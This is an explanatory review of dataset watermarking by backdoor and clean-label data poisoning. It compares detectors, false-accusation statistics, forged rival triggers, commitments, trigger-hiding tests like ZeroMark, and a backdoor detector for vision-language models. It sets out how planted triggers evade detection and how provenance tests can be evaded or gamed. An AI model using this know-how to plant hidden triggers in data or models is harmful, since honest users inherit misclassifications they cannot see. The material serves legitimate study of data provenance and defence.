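A user usually doesn't know whether a dataset contains marks and can't find out from the number of images a detector flags. On unmarked CIFAR-10, ASSET flagged 37% of the images, probably because its inner step always selects some images as suspicious and then increases their loss. Telltale flagged 1.24%, or about 620 images. With 25 Narcissus marks in the data, Telltale's rates imply about 330 flagged images, 24 of them marked.

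Labels matter more once a person inspects the flagged images. Someone can look through 330 images in an afternoon, and a few dozen ships labelled "dog" would be obvious. The 24 Narcissus images would be harder to spot because they would all have correct labels and be mixed in with about 300 other flagged images, which are often odd for other reasons. In two other tests, Gao and colleagues found that the model misclassified about 59% of the unmarked images that Telltale had wrongly flagged.

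A user who only wants to remove a possible watermark doesn't need to confirm that it exists. Discarding 330 images out of 50,000 would do almost no harm, and discarding 620 from an unmarked dataset would do little more. So a correct label protects the mark better from recognition than from removal.

### From attacks to watermarks

None of the studies by Luo, Khaddaj, Pan or Gao tested marks as dataset watermarks. This hardly matters for BadNets, Blended and label-consistent marks, because watermark owners use the same alterations. Tang and colleagues did test how stealthy watermarks are, but did not compare them with poisoned-label ones. The results are less informative about SSCL-BW and X-Mark, whose generators alter each image differently.

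They also provide little information about untargeted watermarks. UBW-P, the poisoned-label version, spreads its wrong labels over all the classes, so the marked samples make up only a small share of each class. That should make it harder for Spectral Signatures to find them. But the labels are random, so a model can't learn to predict them from the trigger. With ten classes, its loss on the marked images stays near log 10, or 2.3, unless it memorises them individually, while its loss on ordinary images falls towards zero. A simple label checker might therefore find these marks more easily than targeted ones.

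Many users fine-tune a pretrained model instead of training from scratch, which makes most detectors less reliable. The features already contain a lot from earlier training, and marked and unmarked images overlap more. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, the seven earlier detectors caught an average of 71% of BadNets (poisoned-label) marks and 53% of Sleeper Agent (clean-label) marks. When they retrained only the last layer, the detectors caught more of the clean-label marks, averaging 63% for Hidden Trigger and 30% for the poisoned-label Blended. The marking rate was 20% for the poisoned-label attacks and 5% for the clean-label ones, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the label. ASSET caught at least 95% of the marks in all four cases.

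On unlabelled images, ASSET detected 97.4% of the marks made by CTRL, the attack that adds a faint frequency pattern, while the best earlier detector found 73.4%. Confusion training needs labels, so it can't be used on these images.

A more recent approach looks for signs of a mark in the finished model. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, study models that describe images in words. They deliberately make such a model hallucinate by adding noise to the image and increasing its reliance on habits learned from text. A model with a backdoor tends to produce its target word again and again, while an unmarked model's mistakes vary. The detector measures the gap between the two most frequent hallucinated words:

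S = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are their shares of all the hallucinated words. It identified models with backdoors with more than 90% accuracy across six attacks and three models.

A user could run this check after training, without knowing the trigger or keeping the data, but it wouldn't show which examples carried the mark. It also needs access to the model's internal scores and a known backdoored model to set the threshold. Guo and colleagues concentrate on attacks that change the labels and leave clean-label attacks to an appendix. The check may not transfer easily to clean-label marks, because correct captions do less to train the model to produce the target word when the picture shows something else.

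## False accusations, harm to users and rival ownership claims

Even a trigger that works on nearly every image can cause problems, and keeping the labels correct does little to prevent them. A model that was not trained on the marked data might also respond to the trigger. Honest users of the dataset train models that make mistakes whenever the trigger appears. An accused developer can also produce a different trigger and claim that it came first.

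### Leaving the answer to chance

As explained earlier, the p-value from a t-test on triggered images isn't the chance of a false accusation. Bouaziz and colleagues add in *Data Taggants* that nobody has proved that an honest model satisfies the test's null hypothesis, and that the usual margins have no theoretical or empirical support. The claim about empirical support is slightly too strong, because Li and colleagues tried several margins on their untargeted marks, but on too few models to establish an error rate.

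An owner can get a guaranteed limit by leaving part of the mark to chance, as in the earlier check against 99 unrelated triggers. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, prove a basic version. Suppose a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article before posting it. To test a model, the publisher ranks all 10⁹ possible numbers by how well the model predicts each one, and calls the result positive if the real number is among the top k. For a model that never saw the article,

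P(false accusation) ≤ k / 10⁹

The limit holds because at most k numbers can be in any model's top k, and the publisher drew one number at random from the 10⁹. The limit requires that the draw was uniform and that the model doesn't depend on the number drawn.

A backdoor watermark with one trigger and one target class gains little from this argument. Suppose the owner draws the target class at random from the ten in CIFAR-10, and an unmarked model happens to send every triggered image to a single class. The chance that this is the owner's class is one in ten, and making 10,000 queries wouldn't lower that chance. The owner needs many separate draws to get a small error rate.

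### Data taggants

Bouaziz and colleagues named their method after the markers that manufacturers add to materials to trace them. The owner creates a set of secret keys, each pairing an image of random pixels with a randomly chosen class. A model trained on the marked data should assign each image to its paired class. The audio keys described earlier are a version of the same idea.

The noise images never appear in the dataset. If a key's class is "dog", the owner takes real pictures of dogs and changes each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. The owner chooses the changes by gradient matching, as in Sleeper Agent, but targets the key instead of triggered images. The pictures keep their correct labels, and an extra term in the objective keeps them looking natural.

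Bouaziz and colleagues don't class this method as a backdoor. A backdoor trigger must change the model's answer on any ordinary image that carries it, whereas a key is one complete input with one expected answer.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the noise images and counts a match whenever the assigned class is among the model's top k answers. With K classes, an unmarked model matches each key with probability k/K, and the number of matches follows the binomial formula used earlier for counting hits. Take ten keys, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and the top ten answers, so that the chance of a match is 1% per key. The probability of three or more accidental matches is

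P(X ≥ 3) = 120 · 0.01³ · 0.99⁷ + 210 · 0.01⁴ · 0.99⁶ + … ≈ 0.00011

or about one in 8,800. This is true even of a model that classifies every noise image as a jellyfish, because the owner drew each label without reference to the model. The large control experiment in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* used random labels in the same way, which is why its measured error rates agreed so well with the formula.

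The way the keys were chosen slightly weakens the calculation. In their experiments, Bouaziz and colleagues drew 20 keys and kept the ten that a surrogate model suggested would be easiest to teach. Ordinary models may already favour the labels of easy keys, so the remaining labels may not be quite random. But an unmarked model can't match more of the ten chosen keys than of the original 20, which limits how far the false-accusation rate can rise. Counted against all 20, the probability of three or more matches is at most 0.10% instead of 0.011%, and the probability of two or more is at most 1.7% instead of 0.43%. An owner who wants a false-accusation rate below 1% should therefore require three matches.

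### How well the keys work on ImageNet

The table gives the share of keys whose class was among the model's top ten answers. The surrogate and the final model were both small vision transformers trained with the same recipe. The figures are averages over four trained models.

| How the owner teaches the keys | 0.001% of dataset marked (%) | 0.01% marked (%) | 0.1% marked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the noise images, with their random labels | 10.0 | 100 | 100 |
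| Noise laid faintly over real images | 10.0 | 10.0 | 55.0 |
| Data taggants | 0 | 5.0 | 87.5 |

With 0.1% of the dataset marked, or about 1,280 images, each of the four models matched eight or nine of the ten keys. An unmarked model would match nine or more with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. Bouaziz and colleagues report 10⁻⁶⁰, but that figure combines all four models, and an owner usually has only one suspect model.

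Marking the data did not measurably reduce accuracy. The transformers averaged 64.2% both when trained on unmarked data and when 0.1% of the data was marked. ResNet-50 scored 77.9% without marks and 77.8% to 78.0% with them. Bouaziz and colleagues still list a slight loss of accuracy as a limitation.

The marks were also hard to detect. Three detectors designed to find altered training data flagged the marked images about as often as the rest. Activation clustering, for example, flagged 48.7% of the marked images and 51.2% of the whole dataset. Some marked images do have a faint visible pattern, which Bouaziz and colleagues compare to film grain.

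The method's main weakness is that the owner has to guess the user's set-up. When the user's data augmentation differed from the owner's, the share of matching keys fell from 87.5% to 32.5%, even with the same architecture. When network size differed as well, the share ranged from 10% to 60% for transformers and from 12.5% to 62.5% for ResNets. When the owner used a ResNet and the user a transformer, or the reverse, about one key in ten matched. An unmarked model matches at least one key out of ten 9.6% of the time, so the owner would learn nothing from one match in ten.

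*Unshaken by Weak Embedding* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found the marks fairly weak in an independent experiment on CIFAR-10. With 1% of the dataset marked and training that adds noise to protect privacy, models gave the right label for 39.8% of the keys. The paper reports that the test for the marks failed when the model returned only labels. However, the basic mislabelled watermark of Li and colleagues also failed that test, even though its trigger succeeded 90.7% of the time, which would be obvious from counting hits. The fault therefore seems to lie partly in the paper's choice of test, since with ten keys and ten classes, four or more matches would occur by chance only 1.3% of the time.

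The guarantee holds whether or not the marked examples have correct labels. In the first row of the table, the owner publishes the noise images themselves with random labels. The same formula applies, and the model learns the keys from a tenth as many examples, but any user who opened the files would see the noise. The guarantee does require the trigger to be independent of the target class. Several clean-label methods design the trigger to suit that class, so an unmarked model may react to it, as happened with the chest X-rays.

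### What honest users are left with

A backdoor can make a model misclassify real inputs, whereas labelling a noise image as a jellyfish does no damage because the image has no correct label. Suppose the owner of a traffic-sign dataset uses a yellow square as the trigger and "speed limit" as the target class. A company that respects the licence and trains on the data in good faith gets a model that misclassifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. The company doesn't know about the square, but others might learn of it from the published images or the owner's test queries.

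It makes no difference to the company whether the owner taught the model the trigger with mislabelled stop signs or with altered speed-limit signs. But an outsider who studies the data is less likely to discover the trigger if the owner used a clean-label method that leaves it out of the published images.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Watermark*, argue that no backdoor watermark can be harmless, since the owner always tests for a mistake. Untargeted marks make the mistakes less predictable, but the model still makes them. Guo and colleagues measure the harm as

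H = share of the owner's test inputs that the marked model misclassifies

and subtract the share that an unmarked model gets wrong to find the extra errors that the watermark causes.

Their own method instead looks for inputs that ordinary models misclassify and teaches marked models to classify them correctly. First, a generator network learns to redraw images in an unfamiliar style. Its training reduces the information shared between a classifier's features for the original and redrawn images, while a second loss term keeps each class recognisable. Unmarked models correctly classified only 13% of the redrawn CIFAR-10 images and 6% of those from Tiny-ImageNet.

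The redrawn images look odd enough for users to notice, so the owner doesn't publish them. The owner instead slightly changes ordinary images, again by at most 16 levels per pixel value, and keeps their correct labels. To find these changes, the owner solves a two-level optimization problem like the one in Sleeper Agent. A model trained on the changed images should have a low loss on the redrawn images but improve less on other unfamiliar styles. If it improved as much on those styles, its skill on the redrawn images would no longer identify the dataset.

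For the test, the owner sends the suspect model ordinary images and redrawn versions of them, and compares the probability of the correct class:

gap = P(correct class, ordinary image) − P(correct class, redrawn image)

An unmarked model should have a large gap. The result is positive if the gap is reliably smaller than a margin τ.

Guo and colleagues compared their method, Domain Watermark, with the seven marks from the 2022 experiments. They state that they marked 10% of the whole dataset, and they averaged results over five runs. Domain Watermark counts as successful when the model classifies a redrawn image correctly.

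| Mark | Labels | CIFAR-10: benign accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: success (%) | CIFAR-10: extra errors (points) | Tiny-ImageNet: benign accuracy (%) | Tiny-ImageNet: success (%) | Tiny-ImageNet: extra errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | wrong | 91.54 | 100 | 91 | 60.02 | 100 | 60 |
| Blended | wrong | 91.60 | 99.96 | 92 | 59.86 | 99.97 | 60 |
| WaNet | wrong | 90.61 | 97.30 | 87 | 57.29 | 96.14 | 51 |
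| UBW-P | wrong | 91.47 | 84.52 | 76 | 56.14 | 84.09 | 44 |
| Label-consistent | correct | 91.64 | 99.98 | 91 | 56.92 | 41.76 | 21 |
| Sleeper Agent | correct | 90.73 | 93.24 | 84 | 56.82 | 87.44 | 47 |
| UBW-C | correct | 86.32 | 89.06 | 80 | 51.79 | 81.20 | 41 |
| Domain Watermark | correct | 90.86 | 90.45 | −77 | 59.10 | 58.06 | −52 |

On CIFAR-10, backdoors with correct labels cause about as many extra errors as backdoors with incorrect labels. On Tiny-ImageNet they cause somewhat fewer, mainly because the label-consistent mark often fails. The same errors make a backdoor harmful and useful as evidence, so a less harmful backdoor generally provides weaker evidence. Domain Watermark avoids this trade-off because its marked models make far fewer errors on the test inputs than unmarked models do.

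The rows for the older clean-label marks don't fit the 2022 results. Sleeper Agent succeeds on 87% of Tiny-ImageNet images here, but in 2022 it succeeded on only 6% of images from the ImageNet subset. CIFAR-10 models marked with the label-consistent attack are now almost as accurate as those with the other marks, although the earlier model lost nearly ten points at the same stated rate. Differences between the networks may explain some of this. A targeted clean-label mark also can't mark 10% of Tiny-ImageNet using only images from its target class. These problems affect the harm comparison less, since any backdoor that works must cause errors.

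### When an honest model is simply good

Domain Watermark has no random draw behind it, so its false-accusation rate depends on how well unmarked models handle unfamiliar images. In the controls, all unmarked models and models with a different mark tested negative:

| Model | CIFAR-10: gap (p-value) | Tiny-ImageNet: gap (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked model | 0.04 (10⁻⁵⁴) | 0.10 (10⁻⁶) |
| Model marked with a different style | 0.79 (1.00) | 0.50 (0.90) |
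| Unmarked model | 0.80 (1.00) | 0.67 (1.00) |

On Tiny-ImageNet, however, training on a different style reduced the gap from 0.67 to 0.50, so training on one unusual style evidently helps a little with another. A large model pretrained on much more varied pictures might therefore classify the redrawn images correctly without having been trained on the watermark. These experiments used ordinary VGGs and ResNets, so an owner would need to run the test on several strong unmarked models before accusing anyone.

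Domain Watermark may also need more altered images than a backdoor does. Guo and colleagues found its success rate promising with 1% of the dataset marked. Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured a success rate below 77% on CIFAR-10 with up to 1% marked. It also gave the weakest test results of the watermarks they compared at these marking rates when the owner could see the model's probabilities.

### Who marked the data first?

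If the test is positive, the accused developer might present a trigger of their own that the model reacts to just as strongly. They could then claim that theirs was the original mark, or that the model reacts to many patterns and the owner's is not special.

*Forging the Unforgeable* includes a proof that the model's behaviour can't settle such a dispute. Let T₁(x) be an input with the owner's trigger and T₂(x) the same input with the rival one, and suppose that for every x

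P[ f(T₁(x)) = target class ] = P[ f(T₂(x)) = target class ]

The owner calculates the test statistic, whether a t-value or a count of hits, only from the model's answers. If the answers have the same distribution for both triggers, so do the statistic and the p-value. No test of this kind can favour one trigger over the other, however many queries the parties send. The argument does not depend on how the owner labelled the marked examples, so it applies to both clean-label and poisoned-label marks.

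The theorem assumes that the rival has found such a trigger and doesn't prove that one always exists. In practice, though, the developer has full access to the model while searching, and the rival trigger only has to do well enough to pass the same test. Such a trigger would make the owner's result harder to rely on, although it wouldn't show that the developer trained on other data.

A dishonest owner can abuse the tests in a similar way. Someone could send ten noise images to a model they had nothing to do with, record its answers and present the pairs as secret keys. All ten would match. With 1,000 classes, the formula for random labels would put the probability of this happening by chance at 10⁻³⁰, but that figure would be meaningless because the labels came from the model. A cheat can also try random keys until one passes. At a false-match rate of 0.001, this takes about 1,000 attempts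 on average, according to *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026), which concerns watermarks in models rather than datasets.

### A dated commitment

The owner can prevent much of this by fixing the mark before anyone trains on the data. A cryptographic commitment does so without revealing it. The owner writes down the trigger or keys, the target class, the margin and the number of queries, adds a long random number r, and computes

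c = hash(r, record)

A hash function turns any file into a short string. The owner hashes the record together with a random number r to get a string c. If the hash function is secure, nobody can work out the record from c, and the owner can't later find a different record that gives the same c. The random number stops outsiders from guessing simple triggers and checking each guess against c. The owner then registers c, with a date, with a trusted authority or on a public ledger, as *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* recommends for model watermarks. In a dispute, the owner reveals r and the record, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

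If the record of the trigger is dated before the suspect model, the owner can't have derived the trigger from that model. A developer who invents a rival trigger after being accused won't have a record that early. The record should also include a hash of the published dataset, to tie the trigger to a particular set of files. *Forging the Unforgeable* says such timestamping is rare in practice because it is costly and complex, and that most datasets are distributed through simple links that leave no permanent record of when a mark was made.

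Even with a commitment, an owner could register 1,000 sets of keys and reveal only the one that matches. If each set has a 0.1% chance of matching an innocent model, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The owner should therefore register one record per dataset and publish the commitment alongside the dataset, or multiply the p-value by the number of records. A dated commitment also doesn't make a trigger reliable. If someone commits to a picture of a tennis ball as the trigger for the class "tennis ball", unmarked models will still react to it. The date shows only who registered a mark first, and that person may not own the data.

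### Testing without showing the trigger

An ordinary test exposes the watermark's secret pattern to the suspect model's developer, who can log the queries, spot the pattern they share, and remove the backdoor or block such inputs before the next test. *ZeroMark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to verify a watermark without including that pattern in its queries.

Suppose the target class is "dog". The owner takes a picture from another class and changes it step by step until it reaches the nearest point where the model's label switches to "dog". The owner then adds small random noise around that point many times and records the model's labels, the only output the test needs. These labels let the owner estimate the gradient there, which is the direction of change that raises the probability of "dog" fastest. A marked model has learned the trigger as a shortcut to "dog", so this direction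 tends to resemble the trigger. The owner compares the two privately, then checks whether the resemblance is stronger for the target class than for the other classes.

On CIFAR-10, the difference in similarity between the target class and the others was 0.07 to 0.35 for marked models, and at most 0.03 for unmarked models and models with a different mark. All the marked models tested positive and none of the others did. The main tests covered BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Domain Watermark, so they don't show how well the method works for a clean-label backdoor.

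ZeroMark works only with marks that have a fixed target class, so it can't verify untargeted ones, and a test on CIFAR-10 takes nearly half an hour. It also hasn't been proven to keep the trigger secret. On one measure of shared information, its queries scored 18.1, close to ordinary images (15.9) and far below images with the BadNets trigger (64.3). But the developer has the model and can calculate the same gradients more accurately than the owner can. If those gradients resemble the trigger, a determined developer might reconstruct it.

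A negative result proves less than a positive one. It doesn't establish that the data went unused, because deliberate evasion can defeat existing schemes. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) showed this for eleven of them.

### Evidence from real disputes

One web search and one news search in December 2026 found no licence dispute or court case that relied on a dataset watermark test. Two searches could easily miss a case, and a privately settled dispute might leave no public trace.

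A watermark can't settle a dispute about what a licence allowed. In one such dispute, Fastcase, which licensed legal data to the company Alexi, sued it for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets, among other claims. According to *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), an account of the case by the law firm Proskauer, Alexi had replied that the agreement was never meant to stop it from using the data as source material for its generative AI product.

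A test could matter more where the defendant denies using the data. Evox Productions, which photographs cars, has sued Stability AI, Runway AI and DeviantArt in a California federal court, alleging that they trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its copyrighted pictures (Law360, *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*). To use such a test, an owner like Evox would have had to mark the pictures before publishing them, and most of the methods described here are for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, rather than for image generators.

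According to Zhang and colleagues, plaintiffs in some lawsuits over training data offer more direct evidence by showing that the model reproduces parts of their work. A long word-for-word match is very unlikely to arise by chance, and the owner doesn't have to prepare anything in advance. For language models that don't repeat their training data so obviously, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, favour statistical watermarks in the text itself. They rely on earlier findings that a model trained partly on watermarked text retains a detectable trace of the watermark.
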